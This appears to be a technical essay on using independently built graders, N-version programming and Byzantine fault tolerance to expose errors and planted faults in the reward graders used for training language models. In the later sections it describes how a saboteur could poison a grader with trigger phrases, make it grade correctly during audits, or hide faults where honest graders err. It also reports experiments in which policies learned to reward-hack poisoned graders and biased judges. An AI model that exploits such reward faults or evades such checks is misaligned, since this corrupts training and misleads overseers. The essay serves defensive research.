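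### Using two different methods

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, both builders come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to builders who have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, and the chance of a joint failure becomes

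P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

With two methods, a covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If the inputs that are hard under method A tend to be easy under method B, the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose graders built by method B also err on 0.003 of rollouts, but their hard 1% is entirely separate from method A's. Then a method A grader and a method B grader never err together, and comparing them exposes every error. A partial overlap is more plausible. If θB is 0.1 on method A's hard rollouts and 0.2 on another 1%, the two graders err together on 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.0003 of rollouts. That is still 33 times what independence predicts, but the second grader exposes 90% of the first one's errors instead of 70%.

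Different methods can therefore help a lot without beating independence. There is also a limit to how much they can hurt. Because (θA − θB)² is never negative,

E[θAθB] ≤ ½(E[θA²] + E[θB²]).

A mixed pair, with one version built by method A and one by method B, fails together no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. It can still fail together more often than the better of those two pairs. Littlewood and colleagues warn that if method B is much less reliable than method A, two versions built by method A may be the better choice.

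Doing better than independence is much harder. In the example, the covariance is negative only if method B's builders err on method A's hard rollouts less often than their own average rate of 0.003. Besides making different mistakes, they have to be almost perfect on the rollouts where method A is weak.

Showing that this has happened also takes many programs. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately seeded errors. The negative result came from 13 programs of one kind and 29 of another, and Littlewood and colleagues call the case "rather a contrived one".

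Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared thousands of old programming-contest entries by people with thousands of programs by language models on three problems. Pairs drawn at random from the same source failed together more often than independence predicts. On one problem, though, some groups of human–AI pairs failed together less often than independence predicts. The human and AI difficulty functions differed greatly on that problem. On 3,725 of its 5,000 test inputs, about 43% of the human programs failed, compared with about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models.

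Almeida and colleagues point out that the most extreme results are misleading. These results came from pairing human programs with programs from weaker models, which failed often but rarely at the same points as the human programs. Nearly all the reliability of those pairs came from the human program.

Opposite biases, like those Bishop found in some pairs of faults, also produce negative covariance. A project could aim for such biases by commissioning one strict grader and one lenient one, though it would then have more disagreements to investigate.

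Building graders by different methods is a safer choice when their outputs are compared than when they vote. Littlewood and Miller proved that if a system fails only when every version fails, then, other things being equal, it is best to use all the available methods and spread them evenly across the versions. With five versions and three methods (A, B and C), AABBC is better than AAABC. An alarm triggered by disagreement is such a system, because it misses an error only if every grader makes it. No equally simple rule exists for a majority vote of three graders.

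Building graders by different methods can make a majority vote less accurate but expose more errors. Suppose that, out of three hard rollouts, method A always misjudges rollouts 1 and 2, method B misjudges 2 and 3, and method C misjudges 1 and 3. With one grader from each method, two graders are wrong on every rollout, so the vote is wrong on all three. Three graders built by method A would have been wrong on only two. But comparing the three different graders reveals a disagreement on every rollout, because exactly one of them is right each time.

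### When the output is a single bit

The calculations so far assume that two wrong graders always agree, which is true when each returns only accept or reject. If graders instead returned a fuller output, and two wrong outputs matched only one time in ten, comparison in the example with θ = 0.3 would miss 3% of the first grader's errors instead of 30%. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) presents a reliability model that separates agreement from correctness for programs with few possible outputs.

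Agreement between graders is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially on hard rollouts. On a hard rollout with θ = 0.3, two graders are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so about one in six of their agreements is wrong.

Voting has a similar weakness. At least two of three one-bit verdicts always agree, so the vote produces an answer even when that answer is unreliable. On hard rollouts in the example, the majority is wrong in 30% of the two-to-one splits. Anyone who assumes the outvoted grader is faulty will therefore sometimes change the only grader that was right.

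One remedy is to compare intermediate results as well as verdicts. Bishop notes that comparison finds more faults if the programs expose some of their intermediate calculations. For a maths grader, the obvious candidate is the extracted answer. Suppose the right answer is 1/2 and a rollout ends with "1/2 or 3/4". One grader extracts only the 1/2. Another extracts both values and accepts the rollout because one of them matches the key. Both graders accept the rollout, so the difference between them shows up only in the extracted answers.

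### Correlation and the effective number of versions

The usual measure of how closely two versions' failures overlap is the coefficient phi. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient, applied to two lists that contain a 1 for each input on which a version fails and a 0 for every other input. If the versions' failure rates are p₁ and p₂, then

phi = (P(both fail) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

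Phi is 1 if the versions fail on exactly the same inputs, 0 if they fail independently, and negative if they fail together less often than they would by chance. For the pair in the example, phi is (0.0009 − 0.000009) / (0.003 × 0.997), or about 0.30.

For two versions with the same low failure rate, phi is almost equal to the chance that one fails when the other has failed, so 1 − phi is roughly the share of one grader's errors that the other exposes. Bishop's ratio D, which divides the joint failure rate by the rate that independence predicts, is 100 for the same pair. D can be very large for reliable programs simply because the predicted rate is so small, so phi is a better guide to whether a second grader would be useful for flagging errors.

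Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used phi to estimate how many independent voters a group is worth. The formula comes from survey statistics:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of versions and ρ is the average phi over all pairs. It follows from the variance of an average. If each version's error indicator has variance σ², the average of n independent ones has variance σ²/n. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is (1 + (n − 1)ρ) times as large. The effective number is how many independent versions would give that same variance.

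As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.3, two graders are worth 1.54 independent ones, three are worth 1.88, ten are worth 2.70, and no number of graders is worth more than 3.33. For the nine language models that Kohli tested as judges, ρ was 0.39 and the effective number was 2.18.

The effective number of graders is useful for deciding when to stop adding graders, but not for calculating how often they will fail. In the example, all three graders err together on 0.01 × 0.3³ = 0.00027 of rollouts. That is 30 times the rate for two independent graders, even though the effective number is nearly two. The formula also treats every pair as equally correlated. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one correlation coefficient could describe joint failures, because the chance of failing together varies from input to input. For instance, the error rate of a majority vote of three graders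 is 3E[θ²] − 2E[θ³], and E[θ³] cannot be calculated from phi.

### What testing can establish

The graders' verdicts alone aren't enough to calculate phi, because a joint error looks the same as correct agreement. A disagreement rate of 0.0042 fits two graders that each err on 0.003 of rollouts and err together on 0.0009, but it fits equally well two independent graders that each err on 0.0021 and almost never err together. Telling these cases apart requires finding the true verdict for a sample of rollouts on which the graders agree.

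Life-critical software cannot be tested as much as it needs to be. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered systems whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than about one in a billion. At that rate, a single system would run for over a million years on average before failing.

Multiple versions seemed to offer a way around this. If three versions each fail independently once in a million executions, a majority vote fails about three times in a trillion. Engineers would only have to measure each version's failure rate. But if the failures aren't independent, engineers also have to measure how often versions fail together, which takes as much testing as measuring the whole system.

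Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails with probability 10⁻⁵ per hour and joint failures occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. The testers might conclude that the versions were independent and estimate the joint failure rate at about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a thousand times too low. Experiments therefore can't establish independence for software this reliable, although they can refute it.

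Most graders are much less reliable than that, so the argument only partly applies to them. Butler and Finelli accept that experiments can confirm or refute independence when failures are frequent enough to observe. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that about 4,600 test cases without a failure give 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, and 46,000 give the same confidence for one in ten thousand. The same numbers apply to joint errors by two graders. A single training step can produce 4,600 rollouts, so most of the work is finding the true verdicts, which would take about 380 hours at five minutes each.

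Littlewood and colleagues also describe a check that takes less work, using each version's failure rate on separate classes of input. Suppose 90% of tasks have integer answers and 10% have sets as answers, and two graders each err 0.1% of the time on integers and 10% of the time on sets. Multiplying the graders' overall error rates predicts joint errors on about 0.00012 of rollouts. Multiplying within each class and then adding, weighted by each class's share of tasks, gives 0.0010, about eight times as many. The true figure is probably higher still, since some sets are harder to grade than others, so this result is best treated as a floor on the joint error rate.

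All these estimates apply only to rollouts like the ones in the test, and training changes the rollouts. At 8,192 verdicts per step, a run of 5,000 steps produces about 41 million verdicts. Suppose one rollout in ten million initially has a feature that makes both graders accept a wrong answer. A test on 46,000 rollouts would almost certainly miss it, but even if its rate never rose, it would appear about four times during the run. The policy would earn a reward each time. Butler and Finelli's problem therefore applies again to exploitable errors, because a shared false accept that is too rare to find in testing can become common during training.

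## Which planted faults a rebuild exposes, and how many honest builders it takes

An honest second builder has no reason to write a saboteur's trigger phrase into a grader, so if two graders reward the same nonsense phrase, their builders have probably been in contact or copied from the same place. The number of versions needed to expose or outvote planted code depends on how many versions the attacker controls. Researchers first studied this problem for networks of computers.

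### Generals and traitors

*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that three processors cannot tolerate one faulty processor if it can send different information to each of the others. Engineers had assumed that the two good processors would outvote it. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the problem as a story about an army camped around an enemy city. Engineers now call a fault Byzantine if the faulty component may do anything, including giving contradictory reports or coordinating with other faulty components.

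In the story, a commander sends each lieutenant an order to attack or retreat. Some of these generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's.

Three generals can't guarantee that the loyal ones will follow the same plan if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports having heard "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. Lieutenant 1 has to attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat after hearing "retreat" from the commander, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

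A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant passes the commander's order to the other two, then follows the majority of the three orders received. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies of the order and at most one false copy. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants all have the same three orders, so they make the same choice.

Coping with *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals. Lamport and colleagues proved this by reducing it to the case of three generals and one traitor. If 3*f* generals could cope with *f* traitors, then three generals could cope with one, because each of the three could play the parts of *f* generals in the solution for 3*f*, and a single traitor would control only *f* parts. But three generals can't cope with one traitor, so 3*f* generals can't cope with *f*.

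This result assumes unsigned messages, which let a traitor misreport what someone else said. If nobody can forge a signature, the loyal generals can agree on an order no matter how many traitors there are. According to Pease and colleagues, agreement with digital signatures needs 2*f* + 1 processors, which is also the smallest group guaranteed to have an honest majority.

### Counting graders

A comparer, which can be a very short program, sends each rollout to every version of the grader and collects the verdicts, so the graders don't have to reach agreement among themselves. If the comparer is trustworthy, contradictory reports from a poisoned grader can't mislead the other graders, because only the comparer receives them.

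Suppose an attacker has compromised at most *f* of the builders. With *f* + 1 versions, at least one is clean. If a planted fault makes the other versions accept a wrong output, the clean one rejects it and the comparer records a disagreement. With 2*f* + 1 versions, the clean ones are a majority, so a vote gives the right verdict.

Suppose *f* = 1 and the policy gives the poisoned fractions grader the trigger phrase followed by 3/4 instead of 1/2. With two versions, one accepts and one refuses, and somebody has to find out which is wrong. With three, two refuse and one accepts, so the rollout gets no reward by majority vote. A fourth participant matters only if no comparer is trusted. For example, several organisations might train a model jointly, each running its own comparer and trusting none of the others. Four of them could agree on a verdict even if one were dishonest. For *f* = 2,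 the corresponding numbers are three, five and seven.

*Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) used a similar division to save money. In this design, 3*f* + 1 machines agree on the order of requests, but only 2*g* + 1 machines execute them, where *f* and *g* are the numbers of faulty machines that the first and second groups can tolerate. The ordering software is a generic library that any service can reuse, so only the second group needs separately written versions. A comparer is equally reusable, and nearly all the cost of rebuilding comes from the graders.

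If an auditor reruns a poisoned grader on stored rollouts, its verdicts can still differ from those it gave during training, because the planted code could check the date or the machine's name and grade correctly for the audit. It is safer to log the verdicts that training used and compare those with the other versions' verdicts. The versions also need to run in separate processes. In Python, one module can replace another's functions while the program is running, so a poisoned grader could alter a clean one loaded in the same process.

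Slow verdicts cause another problem, which *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains for networks. If *f* of *n* machines are faulty, a system that must not stall has to proceed after *n* − *f* replies, since the faulty machines may never answer. But the missing replies may be from honest machines that are slow, so *f* of the replies received could be false. The honest replies outnumber the false ones only if *n* − 2*f* is greater than *f*, so *n* must again be at least 3*f* + 1. If one of three graders is poisoned and the comparer moves on after two verdicts, it may have one true verdict and one false one. Even a trustworthy comparer has to wait for the third verdict or discard the rollout.

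All these counts hold only if every clean grader is correct. If up to *e* clean graders also err on the same rollout, exposing the poison takes *f* + *e* + 1 versions and outvoting it takes 2(*f* + *e*) + 1. With one poisoned grader and one mistaken clean grader, exposing the poison takes three versions and outvoting it takes five.

In the earlier example, each clean grader errs on 30% of hard rollouts. If the trigger appears on a hard rollout with a wrong answer, a clean second grader therefore misses the poison 30% of the time. A vote among one poisoned and two clean graders goes wrong whenever either clean grader errs, which is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, of the time. On easy rollouts the clean graders are almost always right, and both methods work. An attacker who knows this will place the fault where honest builders already struggle, or in a gap in the specification. If someone finds such a fault,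 it may also pass for an honest bug, because a slightly loose numerical tolerance is much easier to explain away than a secret phrase.

A third grader may not need to run on every rollout. *ZZ and the Art of Practical BFT* (Wood, Singh et al., 2009) describes a system that runs *f* + 1 copies of a service in normal conditions and starts more only when something fails. A grading service could likewise run two versions and add a third only when they disagree. In the earlier example with two honest graders, the third would run on 0.42% of rollouts.

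### How far one attacker can reach

The value of *f* is a guess about the attacker. Yin and colleagues describe a known limit on the number of faulty servers as a strong assumption, and for graders that assumption is probably the weakest part of the argument. If someone bribes two of three builders, the vote accepts the planted fault and makes the clean grader look faulty.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising any given builder. If these chances are independent, the attacker compromises at least two of three builders about 0.03% of the time. If all three builders work for the same supplier and the attacker comes in through that supplier, the chance is 1%, the same as for a single grader. As with honest bugs, the first calculation doesn't apply because the failures aren't independent.

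Castro and Liskov wrote that independence under attack requires each machine to run different service code and a different operating system, and to have its own root password and administrator. Three builders who share a code repository or an administrator may therefore count as only one independent builder, even if they never discuss the grader. The data-centre model in *Visigoth Fault Tolerance*, by Porto, Leitão and colleagues, similarly separates non-malicious arbitrary faults from correlated attacks.

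Every extra builder who sees the answer key is also another person who could leak it. Yin and colleagues point out a similar risk with copies of a service, where extra and more varied copies make the service harder to corrupt but easier to spy on, because an attacker who wants secrets only has to break into the weakest copy.

### Using versions that already exist

Castro and Liskov showed in 1999 that a system can tolerate Byzantine faults without being slow. Their replicated file system took only 3% longer than a standard one on a benchmark of software development work. But they acknowledged that it could not mask an error present in every copy, and commissioning several file systems from scratch would have been very expensive.

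In *BASE* (2003), Castro, Rodrigues and Liskov offered a cheaper way, which they called opportunistic N-version programming. It uses products that competing vendors have already written. The products don't behave identically, so the team wrote a common specification and a layer of code, called a conformance wrapper, that makes each product follow it. In one experiment, four copies of a file service, enough to tolerate one Byzantine fault, ran on Linux, Solaris, OpenBSD and FreeBSD. The new code had 1,105 semicolons, compared with 17,735 in the related parts of the Linux kernel. The mixed system took 4% longer than the slowest of the four systems running alone, and almost five times as long as the fastest.

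The same approach could work for graders, since several maths checkers already exist. They would need wrappers too, or they would constantly disagree simply because they have different rules about what to accept.

Castro and colleagues measured speed and code size, but not how often the four systems would fail together. They only argued that competition would keep the vendors' products independent. They used the same wrapper code around the different file systems, so a fault planted in the wrapper would have reached all four copies. They kept the wrapper simple partly to avoid introducing errors.

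Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) supplied some of the missing evidence in *Analysis of OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*. They took 2,270 valid security flaws in eleven operating systems from the US National Vulnerability Database's entries for 1994 to 2011, and counted how many affected more than one system.

Operating systems from different families shared very few flaws. OpenBSD and Windows 2000 had three in common, and NetBSD and Ubuntu had none. Systems in the same family often shared many. Windows 2000 and Windows 2003 had 265 in common, more than half of the flaws in Windows 2000. Linux distributions shared fewer than Garcia and colleagues expected, apparently because each customises its own kernel and system software.

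The results are less reassuring for the systems used in the BASE experiment. OpenBSD and FreeBSD come from the same family and shared 57 flaws, over a third of OpenBSD's total. Two of the flaws that Garcia and colleagues list, one in a remote login service and one in a kernel function, affected OpenBSD, FreeBSD and Solaris. Either flaw could have let an attacker compromise three of the four copies, but the design could tolerate only one compromised copy.

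The most widespread flaw affected six systems, from both the BSD and Windows families. It was in the networking code, which developers often reuse across operating systems. A popular library such as SymPy poses a similar risk for graders, because two graders from different companies may call the same function to compare expressions.

Most of the flaws behind these figures were accidents, and a planted fault might have spread less widely. A shared entry in the database doesn't prove that one attack would work on both systems, though Garcia and colleagues assumed it would. Still, the difference between the figures across families and within them is large enough to justify tracing where the code came from before counting versions.

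### Rebuilding a compiler

The closest precedent for exposing planted faults by rebuilding involves compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson described how a compiler could hide malicious code from anyone who read its source. An earlier Air Force evaluation of the Multics operating system had described the same danger.

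The attack needs two alterations to the compiler. The first adds a back door to the machine code when the compiler recognises the source of a login program. The second adds both alterations to the new compiler when the compiler recognises its own source. The attacker can then delete every trace from the source. Anyone who recompiles the clean source with the altered compiler gets another altered compiler, so neither reading the source nor rebuilding it with the same tool reveals the attack.

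Joseph and Avizienis proposed using several separately written compilers to detect and outvote a corrupted one. Garcia and colleagues call this the seminal work on using diversity for security. David A. Wheeler later developed a different check that needs only one extra compiler, which he explains in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

The simplest case is a suspect compiler that, according to its supplier, came from compiling its own source with itself. The check has three steps:

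1. Compile the suspect's source with a separate, trusted compiler. The result is a new compiler. Its machine code looks different from the suspect's, because a different tool generated it, but it should behave as the source describes.
2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect, bit by bit.

If the suspect is clean, it and the new compiler follow the same instructions, so they should turn the same source into identical machine code. If the suspect contains malicious code that isn't in the source, the machine code differs. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a small malicious Lisp compiler.

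To go unnoticed, an attacker has to subvert both the suspect compiler and every compiler used to check it. Wheeler notes that defenders can choose those compilers after the attack, or write one themselves. The trusted compiler may be slow or even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect the check. This resembles the *f* + 1 count for graders, where one clean version is enough to reveal a disagreement.

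The exact comparison works because both files come from the same source code. That code and the compiler's rules determine every bit of the output, and the trusted compiler is only a different way to produce it. Two graders written by separate builders from an English specification share no source code. Their machine code would differ even if both were perfect, so the only thing to compare is their behaviour.

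Comparing behaviour is a weaker test than comparing files. Identical files behave identically on every input, including inputs with a trigger nobody has thought of, whereas two graders that agree on a million rollouts may still disagree on the next one. The rarer the trigger, the more comparisons it takes to encounter it. In Wheeler's method, an honest bug in the trusted compiler usually makes the files differ, which causes a false alarm. An honest bug in a grader can also cause a false alarm, but it can instead make a clean version agree with a poisoned one.

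An exact comparison can still show whether somebody replaced a grader after its review. If the grader that runs in training is a compiled program, its owner can rebuild it from the source that reviewers read and check that the files match. This wouldn't catch a fault planted in the source itself, so somebody still has to read the source. Wheeler says plainly that his method has the same limit.

### Where the poison is

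A rebuild can expose a planted fault only if the builders rebuild the part that contains it. The table applies this to the main places where an attacker could insert a fault.

| Place of insertion | Does a rebuild expose it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One builder's code | Yes, if the trigger appears in a compared rollout | The other builders have no reason to write the same fault |
| Shared specification | Rarely | Every builder implements the planted rule, unless one of them questions it |
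| Shared answer key or tests | No | Every version checks outputs against the same altered entries |
| Shared library | Only if the versions use it differently | Versions that make the same call get the same wrong result |
| Shared AI model | Not reliably | A model that writes every version, or that every version consults, may repeat the same fault |
| Harness | Only if someone builds a second harness | The harness can change a rollout before grading or a verdict afterwards |
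| Comparer | No | It can hide the disagreements that the rebuild produces |

Lamport and colleagues anticipated the problem with the answer key. Voting assumes that every working processor uses the same input, and their algorithms can guarantee this. But if the input device is faulty, the processors will all agree on a result computed from a meaningless value. For a missile defence system, they suggested having several radars as well as several processors. For a maths grader, that would mean working out the reference answers again without seeing the first set. This would have caught the geometry problem whose key gave 48 instead of 24, and would catch a planted error of the same kind.

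DeepSeek's proof checker and the Kimina server shared a Lean 4.9.0 bug. The bug was accidental, but a fault planted in the same place would have had the same effect. Adding more checkers that used Lean 4.9.0 in the same way would not have exposed either one.

The comparer can be very simple, so its owner can read all of it and test it on two graders known to disagree. The harness is usually much larger. A separately built harness may also give different results from the first for harmless reasons, such as different time limits, which makes planted faults in it harder to recognise.

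### Experiments with planted errors

Some experiments have planted false accepts in graders, mainly to study how training responds. Gupta and Joshi describe one by Egashira and colleagues, who trained models on arithmetic tasks with a rule-based grader and made it reward wrong outputs that contained a chosen word. With a clean grader, the trained model solved 85.6% of the tasks on its first attempt. When the grader rewarded wrong outputs containing "python", the figure fell to 0.6%. When it rewarded wrong outputs that opened with "Certainly", the figure levelled off at 64.3%. Another trigger worked only half the time, and the model didn't learn to exploit it.

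The damage tracked the product of how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the policy used it before training began. Random errors are much less effective for a saboteur. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, one model still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark after the researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without the flips. A different model, however, collapsed when 30% were flipped.

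An attacker could also plant a bias in a language model that serves as the judge. In one set of experiments, policies learned to exploit six of eight such biases, after 68 to 478 training steps. Access to the policy's earlier training data might let an attacker make the bias easier for the policy to discover. Gupta and Joshi report a study of six models that were first trained on examples, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

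These experiments used fairly crude poisoning, which caused a loss of accuracy that any trustworthy test would reveal. A careful saboteur would prefer a policy that still solves its tasks but has also learned some unwanted behaviour. The results do not show how easily a poisoned grader could produce such a policy.

Comparing graders seems to have one advantage over checking compilers. Malicious code in a compiler can stay inactive until long after the check, but poison that works through rewards has to change some verdicts during training, or the policy learns nothing from it. If a clean grader also scores every training rollout, each changed verdict appears as a disagreement. Checking only a sample of rollouts can miss some of these disagreements, especially early in training, when the trigger may still be rare.

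The closest thing to a rebuilt grader in Gupta and Joshi's survey is Egashira and colleagues' test of an oracle, a checker that is always right. With the oracle used on one step in ten, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required the oracle on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger. A rebuilt grader makes mistakes of its own, so using it occasionally would probably work no better. But the oracle only supplied rewards on its own steps. If it had also checked the grader's verdicts on the other steps, the first wrong answer rewarded for containing "python" would have exposed the planted fault.

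## Choosing who rebuilds the grader: people, suppliers or AI coding agents

*Reliability via n version programming* points out that when people write the programs, N independent versions cost about N times as much as one. AI coding agents have lowered that cost. An agent is a language model with tools for writing, running and correcting code. It can turn a specification into a working program with very little human effort, so a team that could once afford one grader can now have ten.

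The ten versions are of little use if they all contain the same mistake. Two coding agents may run the same model, or different models trained on much the same text and code. Several research groups have tested whether using a different model gives as much independence as using a different team.

### The 1986 experiment, repeated with agents

Ron and colleagues gave the original launch interceptor specification to five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode), which together ran 23 models. Each model wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 configurations. All received 15 worked examples and a function for comparing real numbers, as the students had in 1986.

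Of the 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. Twelve never delivered the required program, five delivered one that crashed, and four delivered one that gave a wrong output. Ron and colleagues ran the 48 programs that passed on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times.

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if they failed independently. The worst program makes this ratio misleadingly low compared with the factor of ten in 1986. A program that fails on one input in a hundred will often fail alongside others by chance, which raises the expected number. Without that program, no more than about 33 joint failures would be expected, but at least 419 still occur.

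Nearly all the overlap seems to come from one geometry mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, a program needs to find the smallest circle that contains all three. Many of the programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same if every angle of the triangle is 90 degrees or less, but if one angle is larger, the circumcircle is too big.

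The points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5) all fit inside a circle of radius 2 centred on (2, 0), but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 4.25. If the radius limit is 3, the points fit, but a program with this fault reports that they don't.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification. That seems wrong for the circle, since the question is clear and the programs' answers were wrong. The explanation fits another fault better, because the specification left open how to test an angle. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used a method that is correct in exact arithmetic but gives different results in borderline cases when combined with the comparison function given to every agent.

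The published counts add up exactly if 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and 16 of those 18 fail on no others. Changing the programming language did not prevent shared failures. Of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 had a phi of 1, meaning that both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the agent helped a little. Among all pairs in which both programs failed at least once, phi was 1 for 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same agent and 87 of 158 pairs (55%) from different agents.

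These figures leave out every pair in which one program never failed, because phi is undefined there. This excludes 615 of the 761 cross-language pairs, and in those pairs a comparison would have exposed any failure. The choice of agent therefore mattered more than the phi values suggest. The 11 Codex programs that passed the acceptance tests never failed, so any of them would have exposed the circle mistake.

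Someone who had one of the 18 faulty programs and picked a second at random from the other 47 had a 36% chance of getting the same fault, and comparing the two would then have exposed none of the 419 failures. The other 64% of the time, the second program's builder would have known the one fact about triangles that the first builder did not, and the comparison would have exposed all 419.

### How much of the gain came from voting

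Ron and colleagues also tested all 17,296 possible trios of programs, with the three programs in each trio voting. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68% of the trios never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. They call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Much of that improvement comes from outvoting one bad program. The 48 programs failed about 18,600 times, and 56% of those failures came from the worst one. The other 47 average 173 failures each, and voting among them removes less than a third of those, compared with about two-thirds when the worst program is included.

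A longer acceptance test would have removed the bad program with less work. The program had only about a 12% chance of passing the 200 random tests it was accepted on, and another 300 would have had a 96% chance of catching it.

Voting helped much less with the shared mistake, the circle fault. This fault affects 37.5% of the single programs, and 31% of the trios contain at least two programs with it. The worst trios fail on the same 419 inputs as a typical faulty program does alone.

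### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

The launch interceptor is only one problem, and Ron and colleagues had one program from each configuration. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles, with five programs for every combination. The researchers dropped the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, much as an acceptance test would.

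They measured what they call redundancy effectiveness, the share of the possible gain from voting that a group of programs achieves:

effectiveness = (R_vote − R_one) / (R_ind − R_one).

R_one is the average reliability of the group's individual members, R_vote is the reliability of their majority vote, and R_ind is the reliability the vote would have if the members failed independently. A program or a vote counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. An effectiveness of 1 means that voting helped as much as it would have if failures were independent, and 0 means that it didn't help at all.

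Single programs had a reliability of 0.88. Voting raised this to 0.90 with three versions and 0.91 with five. The effectiveness with five versions was 0.44, which implies that independent programs would have reached about 0.95.

The measure makes it possible to compare different ways of varying the versions:

| Versions in the vote | Effectiveness, three versions | Effectiveness, five versions |
|---|---|---|
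| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All from the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| More than one model | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model made by far the biggest difference, while changing the prompt made almost no difference, even though one prompt asked for unconventional or creative solutions. Giving the same model a new prompt therefore does not make it a different builder.

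The baseline treats all the tests for a problem as equally hard. Some of the missing gain therefore reflects the effect Eckhardt and Lee described, in which builders, human or AI, fail together on the harder inputs. Nogueira and colleagues partly dealt with this by analysing ordinary and extreme inputs separately. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, and on extreme inputs 72% did.

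Mixing different models did not make up for weak ones. The best model, GPT-OSS, had a reliability of 0.98 on its own, and no mixture beat it. Pairing it with GPT-4.1-mini gave 0.97. Mixing two weak models, Ministral-3 and the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder, made five-version votes worse than a single program. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise testing the strongest single model before using a group of models.

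That advice is about voting, where a weak version can help outvote a strong one. A weaker second grader can still raise useful alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first, though someone has to investigate its false alarms. The least correlated pair in the study, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions and 0.69 with five.

Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, found a similar contrast with ten small open models from five families. At best, the models together solved 83% more problems than the strongest one alone, so models from different families can solve different problems. But selecting the candidates most similar to the rest often favoured a popular wrong answer, which they call the "popularity trap". A lab that asks ten models to write a grader and keeps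 the most typical one could likewise choose a grader with a common error.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most of the programs shared one misconception. The task was to work out which cells of a grid were connected, and these programs relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions instead of checking where the cells were. Comparing the programs would still have exposed some of the failures, because the misconception did not always cause failures on the same inputs.

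None of these studies included the strongest models available at the end of 2026. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the mistakes that remain may be just as alike.

### Pairing a person with a model

To measure what a second program adds, Almeida and colleagues divided the average failure rate of a single program by the rate at which both programs in a pair fail on the same input. A result of 200 means that the second program also fails on about one in 200 of the inputs on which the first one fails.

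One of their problems is to determine whether a factorial is divisible by a given number. Among programs that failed on an average of one input in 100,000, the ratio was 119 for two AI programs, 212 for two human-written programs and 407 for one of each. Another problem is to count the steps in a number sequence. At an average of one failure in 10,000 inputs, the ratio there was 3,344 for two AI programs, 168 for two human-written programs and 6,342 for one of each.

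The mixture has to be deliberate. When the researchers pooled all the programs for the second problem and drew pairs at random, the ratio was only 561, because many pairs consisted of two human programs with the same faults.

The ratios are so large partly because Almeida and colleagues removed the less reliable programs step by step, until most of those left were perfect. A perfect second program, whoever wrote it, exposes every failure in the first, so the order of the ratios is better evidence than their size.

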